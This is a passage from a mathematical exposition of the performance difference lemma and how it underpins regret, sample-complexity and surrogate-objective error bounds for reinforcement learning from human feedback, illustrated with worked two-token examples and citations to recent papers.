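# The Performance Difference Lemma in Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

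## What a regret bound for learning from human feedback measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs instead of a score that a programmer wrote in advance. Developers adopted it for goals that are hard to specify, such as a helpful manner, and ChatGPT made it widely known. It is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Theorists study RLHF by proving bounds on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one available. Many of these proofs start from the performance difference lemma, an exact identity for the gap in value between two policies.

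### Decision processes and value functions

A finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) models a task that lasts H steps. At step h, the learner sees a state sₕ, picks an action aₕ and collects a reward rₕ(sₕ, aₕ). The next state is then drawn from a distribution that depends only on sₕ and aₕ. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state at each step.

The value Vₕ^π(s) is the total reward that a learner in state s at step h can expect from there to the end by following π. The action value Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same quantity for a learner who takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Two equations tie them together, with V equal to zero after the last step:

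Qₕ^π(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)]

Vₕ^π(s) = average of Qₕ^π(s, a) over actions a that π takes in s

The advantage, Aₕ^π(s, a) = Qₕ^π(s, a) − Vₕ^π(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average at that state. Over the policy's own actions it averages to zero. The occupancy dₕ^π(s, a) is the probability that a learner following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Writing J(π) for the expected reward of a whole episode,

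J(π) = Σₕ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ dₕ^π(s, a) · rₕ(s, a).

A policy therefore affects J only through its occupancy, so an error in the reward matters in proportion to how often the policy reaches it.

Papers scale rewards differently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) normalises the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) allows a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total over H steps can reach H. Comparing powers of H across papers therefore requires checking how each one scales rewards.

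### From comparisons to a policy

In RLHF, the learner gets human preferences instead of a reward function. Training usually starts from the reference policy π_ref, a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on written demonstrations. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements on many models. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer.

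To get from verdicts to numbers, most analyses adopt the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The learned reward r̂ is the function in a chosen class that makes the recorded preferences most likely. If the reward is linear in known features of the prompt and response, finding r̂ is ordinary logistic regression on differences of features. Liu and colleagues stress that this method can identify only differences in reward, because adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change the probabilities.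 The constant does not affect comparisons between policies, since it changes their values by the same amount.

The last stage trains a policy on r̂ with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Written with the true reward, the KL-regularised objective is

J_β(π) = E[r*(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

where y is a response from π, and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as p puts weight on responses that are rare under q. A large β keeps the policy close to π_ref. Several papers write η for 1/β, so their "large η" means a weak penalty.

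The learner can only maximise this expression with r̂ in place of r*. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem, overoptimisation. The policy drifts towards responses that the data barely cover, where r̂ is inaccurate, and its true quality falls while its score under r̂ keeps rising.

### One action or many

Text generation fits the framework above in two ways. In the contextual-bandit view, the prompt is the state and the entire response is one action, so the episode has length H = 1. In the token-level view, which *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail, the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so it is deterministic. Each partial response can arise in only one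 way, so for a given prompt its occupancy is the probability that the policy writes it.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit view is that transitions are deterministic, so there are no dynamics to explore. But the set of actions is enormous, with about 10⁴⁷⁰ actions for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens.

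In practice, training mixes the single-action and token-level views. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the classical pipeline fits the reward as if the response were a single action, then optimises the policy token by token, with the learned reward arriving only at the final token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proposes rewards on individual tokens instead. If the reward comes only at the end and later steps are not discounted, each policy has the same regularised value under both views. The reason, given in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025), is that the KL divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences over its tokens.

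The choice of view changes the structure a proof can use. In the bandit view, Q is the reward itself, so the performance difference lemma only restates the definitions by subtracting one average reward from another. In the token-level view (leaving the KL penalty aside), the Q-value of a token is the final score the policy can expect after writing it. The token's advantage is that expected score minus the policy's average at the same point. Here the lemma goes beyond the definitions by breaking the gap between two policies into these per-token advantages.

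### Gap, regret and sample complexity

Let π̂ be the learned policy and π* the comparator, usually the optimal policy. The suboptimality gap is J(π*) − J(π̂). Both values depend on the true reward r*, which no one observes, so measurement alone is not enough and the gap must be bounded by a proof. Huang and colleagues allow any policy as the comparator and require a small gap only against policies that the data cover well, which is a weaker guarantee but easier to prove. Work on KL-regularised learning replaces J with J_β, which includes the KL penalty, and its comparator is the policy that maximises J_β. A small gap in J_β does not imply a small gap in J, since the best policy under the penalty may earn much less reward than the best policy without it.

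A learner that gathers fresh comparisons as it goes produces a sequence of policies π₁, …, π_T over T rounds. Its regret is the sum of their gaps:

Reg(T) = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)].

Regret counts every suboptimal policy the learner uses, including those it tries only to gather information. Learning from comparisons requires two responses per round, so a definition of regret must specify whether to count both. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) counts only the policy behind the first response of each pair, so a poor second response adds nothing to the regret.

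A learner with a fixed dataset has no rounds over which to sum the gap, so the natural measure is sample complexity, the number of samples after which the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Steier calls this the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee and argues for it where mistakes have serious consequences. In a clinical trial, good average performance over thousands of patients can still mean poor treatment for the early ones.

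A regret bound implies a sample complexity bound. If we choose uniformly at random from the T policies played over T rounds, the chosen policy's expected gap is Reg(T)/T.

- If Reg(T) ≤ c√T, the gap is at most c/√T, which drops to ε once T reaches c²/ε².
- If Reg(T) ≤ c·log T, the gap is at most c·log T/T, and T of order (c/ε)·log(c/ε) is enough.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) use this argument to compare the two measures in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. With c = 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds under the first bound and about 650 under the second. Reaching a gap of 0.001 takes a million rounds under the first and about 9,100 under the second. The reverse conversion requires more, because a guarantee at one value of ε does not limit how badly the learner did before reaching it. Steier reviews a stronger guarantee, uniform-PAC, which holds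 for all ε at once and does imply a regret bound.

In this literature, √T is the usual rate for regret in plain expected reward, and the logarithmic rates are for regret in J_β. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) was the first to prove a sample complexity of order 1/ε in the one-step problem, with a lower bound of the same order, but its result assumes a reference policy with good coverage. Zhao and colleagues then proved logarithmic regret without that assumption for learners who observe rewards directly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves the same rate in T for learners who see only comparisons and don't construct confidence bounds.

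But the constant c can cancel the whole advantage. When the learner observes rewards between 0 and 1, the bound of Wang and colleagues for greedy sampling is of order (1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor (1/β)·e^(2/β) is about 7 at β = 1 and nearly five billion at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and show that deliberate exploration gives a sharper bound when the penalty is weak.

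### Whether the data cover the comparator

Suppose the comparator gives response A with probability 0.5, while the policy that generated the data gave it with probability 0.01, a ratio of 50. If r̂ is wrong by 0.2 on A and exact everywhere else, its average error is 0.002 over the data, which is easy to miss in a held-out test, but 0.1 over the comparator's responses.

Concentrability is the general form of this ratio. The single-policy version is

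C* = the largest value, over all h, s and a, of dₕ^π*(s, a) / dₕ^data(s, a).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, for finite state spaces, on the order of |S|H²C*/ε² samples are enough, where |S| is the number of states. If C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

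Huang and colleagues replace the maximum with the mean of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the comparator's responses. If the comparator splits its probability evenly between A and a response B that makes up the other 99% of the data, the maximum is 50 and the mean is about 25. All-policy concentrability is stricter because it takes the worst case over every policy that the learner might output. In this example, that includes the policy that always answers A, whose ratio is 100. Methods that use r̂ without adjusting for its uncertainty generally need the all-policy condition, while pessimistic methods, which lower uncertain reward estimates, can work with the single-policy one.

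*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures coverage relative to a baseline distribution, because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. The coverage coefficient is zero when the baseline is the comparator's own occupancy; this has no counterpart when rewards are explicit.

Long responses make coverage harder. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so a comparator that favours each of 100 tokens by a factor of 1.1 has a ratio of about 13,800. Steier considers a guarantee vacuous at a coefficient of 10,000, even in a problem with only five features.

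For someone training a real language model, such bounds are most useful for understanding how fast the loss should shrink with more comparisons, why comparisons among the responses a good policy would give help more than others, and how much a weaker KL penalty may increase the loss. They do not predict the loss of a particular run. C* depends on the unknown π*, so, as Steier notes, nobody can compute it exactly from data. Most proofs also assume realisability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class from which r̂ comes. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, object that this often fails in practice, and cite a well-known case in which the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy 175 billion. Many analyses also assume exact optimisation, which training only approximates. Finally, r* is whatever reward explains the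 annotators' choices, good or bad. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF. If annotators favour long answers for being long, r* rewards length too, and a policy with zero regret will give needlessly long answers.

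## The lemma, its proof and its two readings

The performance difference lemma compares two policies, π and π′, on the same task. Let π act, and score each of its actions by its advantage under π′. The expected sum of these scores is exactly the difference in value:

J(π) − J(π′) = Σₕ E[Aₕ^π′(sₕ, aₕ)], with (sₕ, aₕ) drawn from dₕ^π.

The states and actions come from one policy and the advantages from the other. The identity holds for any two policies, however far apart.

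Because the advantages of π′ average to zero over its own actions, there is a second way to write the contribution of a single state. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* use this version:

average of Aₕ^π′(s, a) over actions a from π = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] · Qₕ^π′(s, a).

A state where both policies choose alike therefore contributes nothing, even if both choose badly there.

Much of the literature works with tasks that never end, and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted occupancy d^π(s, a) is then (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), and the lemma reads

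J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π′(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d^π.

The factor 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, takes the place of H. It is 100 for γ = 0.99.

### Two proofs

In *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, Sun (2021) proves the discounted form by adding and subtracting one Bellman step and leaves the finite-horizon form as an exercise. The solution takes four lines, with the first state s₁ fixed and a₁ drawn from π throughout.

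1. By the Bellman equation for π, V₁^π(s₁) − V₁^π′(s₁) = E[r₁ + V₂^π(s₂)] − V₁^π′(s₁).
2. Subtract and add E[r₁ + V₂^π′(s₂)], the value of taking one action from π and then following π′. The rewards r₁ cancel in the first pair of terms, which leaves E[V₂^π(s₂) − V₂^π′(s₂)] + E[r₁ + V₂^π′(s₂)] − V₁^π′(s₁).
3. The middle term is E[Q₁^π′(s₁, a₁)], by the definition of Q.
4. Subtracting V₁^π′(s₁) from it gives an advantage, so the difference equals E[V₂^π(s₂) − V₂^π′(s₂)] + E[A₁^π′(s₁, a₁)].

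The remaining term is the same difference in value one step later, at a state s₂ that π has reached. Repeating the four lines there splits off E[A₂^π′(s₂, a₂)], and so on. After H rounds the remaining term is zero, because no reward follows the last step. In the discounted case, each round multiplies the remaining term by γ, so it tends to zero.

The original proof, by Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, does all the rounds at once. Along any run of π, the terms rₕ + Vₕ₊₁^π′(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ^π′(sₕ) add up to the total reward minus V₁^π′(s₁), since every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Nothing in this cancellation depends on V^π′ being the value of a policy. For any function v that is zero after the last step,

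J(π) − E[v₁(s₁)] = Σₕ E[rₕ + vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − vₕ(sₕ)], with states and actions from π.

*A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) and *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) both prove the discounted version of this statement. The term in brackets is now a Bellman error, the difference between the estimated value of a state and the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. An analysis that sums Bellman errors along a policy's path can therefore rely on the same cancellation without mentioning advantages.

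Another proof changes one policy into the other a step at a time. Let πᵏ be the policy that follows π for the first k steps and π′ from then on, so that π⁰ is π′ and π^H is π. The policies πᵏ and πᵏ⁻¹ differ only at step k. Both follow π until then, so they reach step k with the same state distribution, dₖ^π, and both follow π′ afterwards. The difference in their values is therefore the expected gain from taking one action from π instead of π′ at step k and then following π′. This is E[Aₖ^π′(sₖ, aₖ)], with sₖ drawn from dₖ^π and aₖ from π. Adding the H differences gives the lemma.

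### The comparator's states or the learner's

To bound the gap J(π*) − J(π̂), an analyst can assign the two roles in either order. Taking the comparator as π gives the *comparator-state reading*:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E[Aₕ^π̂(sₕ, aₕ)], with (sₕ, aₕ) from dₕ^π*.

Taking the learner as π, and changing the sign, gives the *learner-state reading*:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σₕ E[Vₕ^π*(sₕ) − Qₕ^π*(sₕ, aₕ)], with (sₕ, aₕ) from dₕ^π̂.

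*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a paper on learning to imitate an expert, states the lemma in this second arrangement, taking the states from one policy and the Q-values from the other.

A two-token response shows the difference. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for "aa", 0 for "ab" and 0.6 for both "ba" and "bb". The best policy writes "aa", for a reward of 1. The learner writes "a" first with probability 0.5, and after an "a" it writes another "a" with probability 0.5. Its value is 0.25 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.55, so the gap is 0.45.

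When the states come from the comparator, the response is always "aa". The learner's value before the first token is 0.55. If it writes a, its expected reward is 0.5, because half the time it then writes b and earns 0. The advantage of the first a is therefore −0.05. After that a, the learner's value is 0.5 and a second a earns 1, so the second a has an advantage of 0.5. The advantages sum to −0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45.

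On the learner's states, each token's loss is the amount by which it lowers the best score still possible. Writing b first lowers that score from 1 to 0.6, and the learner does so half the time, for an expected loss of 0.2. The learner reaches the state after a with probability 0.5, and there it writes b with probability 0.5 and loses 1, for an expected loss of 0.25. If the first token is b, the second causes no further loss. The total expected loss is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

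The step-by-step proof shows why the two readings have different parts but the same total. Correcting the learner's first token and then its second moves its value from 0.55 to 0.5 and then to 1, and these two changes are the parts in the comparator-state reading. Correcting the second token first moves the value from 0.55 to 0.8 and then to 1, which gives the parts in the learner-state reading.

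This matters for deciding which token was at fault. The first token a is slightly harmful under the comparator-state reading, which is correct for this learner because it does better starting with b as long as it handles the second token badly. Under perfect play, however, a is the right choice. A single term of the comparator-state sum can thus be negative, so it can't be read as the damage done at that step. Every term of the learner-state sum is at least zero when the comparator is optimal.

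The two readings also make different demands on data and knowledge.

| | Comparator-state reading | Learner-state reading |
|---|---|---|
| States that matter | Those π* visits | Those π̂ visits |
| Values that matter | Those of π̂ | Those of π* |
| Easy to obtain | Values of π̂, by running it and scoring the results | States of π̂, by running it |
| Hard to obtain | Data on where π* goes | Values under optimal play |

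With a fixed dataset, the comparator-state reading is usually more convenient. It requires accurate estimates only at the states the comparator visits, so single-policy concentrability is enough. The learner-state reading requires them at every state the learner may visit, so a direct argument needs the stricter all-policy condition. When the learner collects fresh data, the learner-state reading is usually more convenient, because the data come from the states the learner visits. In imitation learning, an expert may also be available to judge the actions at those states, which supplies the missing values.

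Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the comparator-state reading turns an estimation error into a bound. Suppose that at each step the learner picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and that at state s no estimate is off by more than e(s). The chosen action can then be worse than any other by at most 2e(s), because the estimates may be too high by e(s) for the chosen action and too low by e(s) for the alternative. Every advantage over the learner at s is therefore at most 2e(s), and the gap is at most the sum of 2e(s) along the comparator's path. The bound depends on the average error over states that a good policy visits, so large errors elsewhere do not affect it. It also contains only one factor of the horizon, whereas Kakade finds two in the standard bounds for approximate value and policy iteration. The argument requires estimates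 of the values of the policy the learner ends up with. Kakade's algorithm meets this requirement by choosing a separate decision rule for each step, starting with the last and working backwards.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford introduced the lemma to analyse an algorithm. Two families of methods were in use, and both had weak guarantees. One estimates action values and switches to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. If e is the largest error in the estimated state values, the new policy may be worse than the old by as much as 2γe/(1 − γ). The other family follows the gradient of the expected reward, and can stall when the policy rarely reaches the states that matter. In their example, a chain of 50 states in which most actions lead away from the goal, a policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach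 the goal, and any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero until it does.

Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, takes only a small step towards the greedy policy. From the current policy π and a proposal π′ it forms a mixture:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s).

The proposal comes from a procedure that aims for a large *policy advantage*, which Kakade and Langford define as the average of A^π(s, a) over states that π visits and actions that π′ takes. Write 𝔸 for the policy advantage, and M for the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the actions of π′. Their lower bound is

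J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term is the gain if π_new visited the same states as π, and the second is a penalty for visiting different ones. The derivation treats the mixture as a coin toss at each step, which selects an action from π′ with probability α. If all earlier tosses selected π, the state distribution is still that of π, and an action from π′ gains the policy advantage on average. At step t, the probability that some earlier toss selected π′ is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and the proof assumes the worst case when this happens. Since α multiplies the whole bracket and the penalty contains another α, the penalty shrinks roughly as α² for small steps while the gain shrinks as α. Any positive policy advantage therefore allows an improvement for small enough α.

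The steps that guarantee improvement are small. If rewards lie between 0 and R, choosing α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/(8R), where Kakade and Langford scale values to lie between 0 and R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the mixture takes only one action in 400 from the proposal, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² proposals, or 7,200 for R = 1 and ε = 0.1. No other policy then has a policy advantage of 2ε or more over the final policy.

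A policy that passes this test can still be far from optimal. In the two-token task, consider a policy that always writes b first and would write b again after an a. It earns 0.6 and never visits the state after a. Changing its action at the states it does visit doesn't help, since starting with an a would lead it to "ab" and a reward of 0. Its best policy advantage is therefore zero, yet the gap is 0.4. In the comparator-state reading, the gap comes from adding the first a's advantage of −0.6 to the second a's advantage of 1, which occurs at a state the policy never visits. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch, because improvement depends on advantages at the states of the current policy, while optimality depends on advantages at the states of the optimal one.

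Their remedy is to start runs from a broad distribution μ over states in place of the task's own starting states. If no policy has a policy advantage of ε or more under those starts, the comparator-state reading gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · maxₛ d^π*(s)/d^(π,μ)(s),

where d^(π,μ) is the occupancy of π in runs that start from μ. The ratio is a form of concentrability. Replacing d^(π,μ) by μ itself removes the dependence on the final policy and costs a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The remedy is also an assumption, since it requires both the ability to restart the task anywhere μ might choose and a μ that covers the good states. For a language model a restart is cheap, because a trainer can begin generation from any partial response. Choosing partial responses that a better policy would write is the hard part.

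### The same formula in control theory

The identity is older than Kakade and Langford's work, which most machine-learning papers cite for it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* also credits Howard (1960), who introduced policy iteration, the method of repeatedly evaluating a policy and switching to the greedy one. Control theorists call the identity the performance difference formula. Cao and Guo (2004), in *A unified approach to Markov decision problems and performance sensitivity analysis*, derive it for discounted and average rewards, and obtain policy iteration from it in both cases.

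Cao (2009), in *Stochastic learning and optimization*, gives the version for the long-run average reward η. Let p_new(s) be the share of time that the new policy spends in state s, and let g_old(s) be the potential of s under the old policy, which is the total reward above the long-run average that a run from s can expect. Then

η_new − η_old = Σₛ p_new(s) · [Δf(s) + Σₛ′ ΔP(s′|s) · g_old(s′)],

where Δf and ΔP are the changes in reward and in transition probabilities when the new policy replaces the old. The bracket is the average advantage of the new policy's action, with the potential in the role of the value function.

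Cao points out that computing the exact difference requires both p_new and g_old, so an engineer must analyse the system under each policy and saves no work over evaluating them one by one. Finding a better policy, Cao adds, is much easier. Since p_new(s) is never negative, a new policy with a bracket of at least zero in every state cannot be worse, whatever p_new is. This is why policy iteration works. Cao also compares the formula with the one for the derivative of η as the old policy moves slightly towards the new. The two are identical except that the derivative has p_old in place of p_new, so it needs only the old policy's states.

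### The error from using the old policy's states

Training methods for language models exploit that substitution. Generating responses is slow, so a trainer samples a batch from the current policy π_old and takes several update steps on it. The lemma gives the value of the updated policy π_new in terms of the states that π_new visits, and the batch contains only states that π_old visited. The usual solution is to use those anyway. The resulting *surrogate objective* is

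L(π_new) = Σₕ E[Aₕ^old(sₕ, aₕ)], with sₕ from π_old and aₕ from π_new.

The trainer does not need new actions either, because weighting each sampled token by the ratio ρₕ = π_new(aₕ|sₕ)/π_old(aₕ|sₕ) gives the same average. L is Kakade and Langford's policy advantage, summed over steps. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) maximises L under a limit on how far the policy may move. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RLHF, approximates that limit by clipping the ratios. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes L as a first-order approximation to the true improvement, meaning that the two have the same value and gradient at π_new = π_old.

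In the two-token example, suppose the learner is π_old and the best policy is π_new. The first token contributes −0.05, as in the comparator-state reading. The second contributes 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, because the learner reaches the state after token a only half the time. The surrogate is therefore 0.2, while the true improvement is 0.45. For a mixture that takes a share α of its actions from the best policy, the true improvement is 0.2α + 0.25α² and the surrogate is 0.2α. At α = 0.1, the true improvement is 0.0225 and the surrogate is 0.02. The surrogate underestimates the improvement here, but in general the error can have either sign.

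Two exact descriptions of the error exist, one for each reading. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the new policy's states and the old policy's advantages, so for them the mistake lies in the states. Qi and colleagues instead write the improvement with the old policy's states and correct each token by the ratios of all the tokens after it. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the same formula by expanding the ratio of the whole response:

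ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_H − 1 = Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) · ρₜ₊₁…ρ_H.

Each term changes the policy that samples one token from π_old to π_new, with π_new sampling every later token. This is the back-to-front proof of the lemma, written with probability ratios. The surrogate sets the later ratios to 1, so it scores each new token as if π_old would finish the response.

Either way, the error comes from pairs of changes, one earlier in the response and one later. If π_new differs from π_old at only one position, the surrogate is exact, because the states before that position and the behaviour after it are unchanged. A response of H tokens contains H(H − 1)/2 such pairs, which is why the classical bound grows with the square of the length.

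Li and colleagues make the count precise in their proof of this bound. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions, meaning the most probability that an update moves from some tokens to others at any one position.

1. At any state, the new policy's average advantage over the old is at most 2D in size, since the policies differ by D and no advantage exceeds 1.
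2. By token t, the distributions of partial responses differ by at most (t − 1)D, because each earlier token adds at most D.
3. Swapping one distribution for the other changes an average by at most twice the largest value times the distance, here 2 · 2D · (t − 1)D.
4. The sum over all tokens is 2H(H − 1)D².

Qi and colleagues prove the same bound, 2ξH(H − 1)D², for rewards of size up to ξ. The classical TRPO bound has γ/(1 − γ)² in place of H(H − 1). This factor is infinite when γ = 1, so the bound is useless for text, where later tokens are not discounted. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) bounds the error by the average KL divergence instead of the worst case, and the constant in its bound also grows as the square of the horizon.

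The distance between two distributions is at most 1, so a proof can cap the growth in step 2. Qi and colleagues use this to derive a second bound, 4ξ times the expected sum of the distances over the tokens. If every position changes by the same D, this bound is 4ξHD, which is linear in length and tighter than the quadratic bound once (H − 1)D exceeds 2. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) extends the analysis to models that generate images in many small steps, and likewise describes the quadratic bound as tighter for small updates and the linear one as tighter for large updates or long horizons. With equal changes, however, the linear bound is tighter only where it exceeds 8ξ, while the true improvement can never exceed 2ξ. The linear bound is therefore useful mainly when an update changes a few positions a lot and leaves the others alone.

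Li and colleagues calculate bounds on the error for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 10⁻⁴ at each token and a maximum reward of 1. The classical bound, which grows as the square of the length, is 1,677. A second bound uses the accumulated KL divergence of partial responses to limit their drift to the square root of the number of tokens. This bound grows as the length to the power 1.5 and gives 35. A third bound is linear in the length and gives 8.2, or 4.1 with separate measurements of total variation. It assumes that the divergence over the whole response is only 0.01, whereas 4,096 tokens at the per-token limit would add up to 0.41. If the total divergence grows in proportion to length, this bound also grows as the length to the power 1.5.

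An error of up to 4.1 is vacuous for a reward that cannot exceed 1, although Li and colleagues present these results as the first non-vacuous guarantees for long responses. For the bound of 35 to fall to 1, the divergence per token would have to be 35 times smaller. In their experiments, they discard every sampled response in which any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. Training on mathematics problems stays stable with a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the calculation, so the guarantee cannot explain the stability. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that discarding responses does not make the bound apply, because the bound requires a small divergence at every state the policies could reach, and a batch contains only some of those states.

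The bounds are more useful for deciding where to restrict an update. Mao and colleagues show that the weight on a change at token t is proportional to H − t, the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a change at the first token carries about ten times the weight of an equal change at token 900. They therefore set stricter limits on early tokens and cap the average change over every prefix. They report the best average scores on recent AIME mathematics competitions for models of several sizes. Their own bound still grows as the square of the response length, but with a smaller constant.

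PPO measures the size of a change by the sampled token's probability ratio, which Qi and colleagues argue is a poor guide to how much probability has moved. Raising a rare token from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although hardly any probability has moved. Lowering a common token from 0.99 to 0.8 moves 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 can stay within the usual clipping limits. Their replacement for PPO limits an estimate of the total variation distance instead.

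Another option is to reduce the error at its source. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) restores the later ratios for a limited number of tokens. Including more ratios reduces bias, but the product of many ratios has high variance, so an intermediate number works best. For agents that alternate between writing and receiving results, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats each complete output as one action and applies the lemma turn by turn. This shortens the horizon from thousands of tokens to perhaps 20 turns. However, the distance between the policies is then measured over whole outputs, and it can be much larger than the distance at a single token.

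The error occurs even when a trainer takes only one step per batch. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) traces the difference between the two policies to two causes. One is staleness, since the model has changed by the time it trains on the later parts of a batch. The other is that the generation software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. This discrepancy is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding error can change which sub-networks process the token. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.9 in one system and 0.001 in the other.

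## Policy optimisation against a learned reward

The errors described so far arise even when the reward is correct. In RLHF the trainer also optimises the wrong reward, since r̂ only approximates r*. Write J_r(π) for the value of π under a reward r. The gap that matters is J_r*(π*) − J_r*(π̂), but training can only narrow the gap under r̂. Adding and subtracting two values under r̂ splits the true gap into three parts:

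- J_r*(π*) − J_r̂(π*), the reward error on the comparator
- J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂), the optimisation error
- J_r̂(π̂) − J_r*(π̂), the reward error on the learner

In the two-token task, suppose r̂ gives 0.8 instead of 1 to "aa", the correct 0 to "ab", and 0.8 instead of 0.6 to anything that starts with b. The earlier learner, which picks each a with probability 0.5, has value 0.55 under r* and 0.6 under r̂. Of its 0.45 gap, 0.2 comes from r̂ undervaluing "aa", 0.2 from imperfect optimisation, and 0.05 from r̂ overvaluing the learner. Further training may not help much, because a policy that always writes b first is optimal under r̂ and still has a gap of 0.4, all from reward error.

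Adding a constant to r̂ shifts loss from one reward-error part to the other without changing their sum. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, therefore measure both errors relative to the average error over the reference policy's responses. The size of these two parts depends on how many comparisons the trainer has and how well they cover each policy. The lemma is needed only for the middle part.

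### An online learning problem at every state

The optimisation error compares two policies under a single reward, so the lemma applies with r̂ in place of r*. Suppose training produces policies π₁, …, π_T, and let π̂ be their mixture, which picks one of them at random and follows it for a whole episode. The value of π̂ is then the average of their values. The comparator-state reading, written with Q-values, gives

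J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂) = Σₕ E[(1/T) Σₜ Σₐ (π*(a|s) − πₜ(a|s)) · Qₜ(s, a)], with s from dₕ^π*,

where Qₜ is the action value of πₜ under r̂.

The state distribution in this formula comes from π*, so it is the same in every round. We can therefore fix a state s and consider the sum over rounds at that state. In each round, the learner commits to a distribution over A actions, and then every action receives a payoff Qₜ(s, a). The sum compares the learner's total payoff with that of a fixed distribution, π*(·|s). This is a standard online learning problem, and some algorithms keep the regret to order √T even if an adversary picks the payoffs. We could not take the same step if the states came from the learner's policy, because their distribution would change with πₜ.

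One such algorithm is exponential weights, with a step size α (which most papers write as η):

πₜ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₜ(a|s) · exp(α Qₜ(s, a)).

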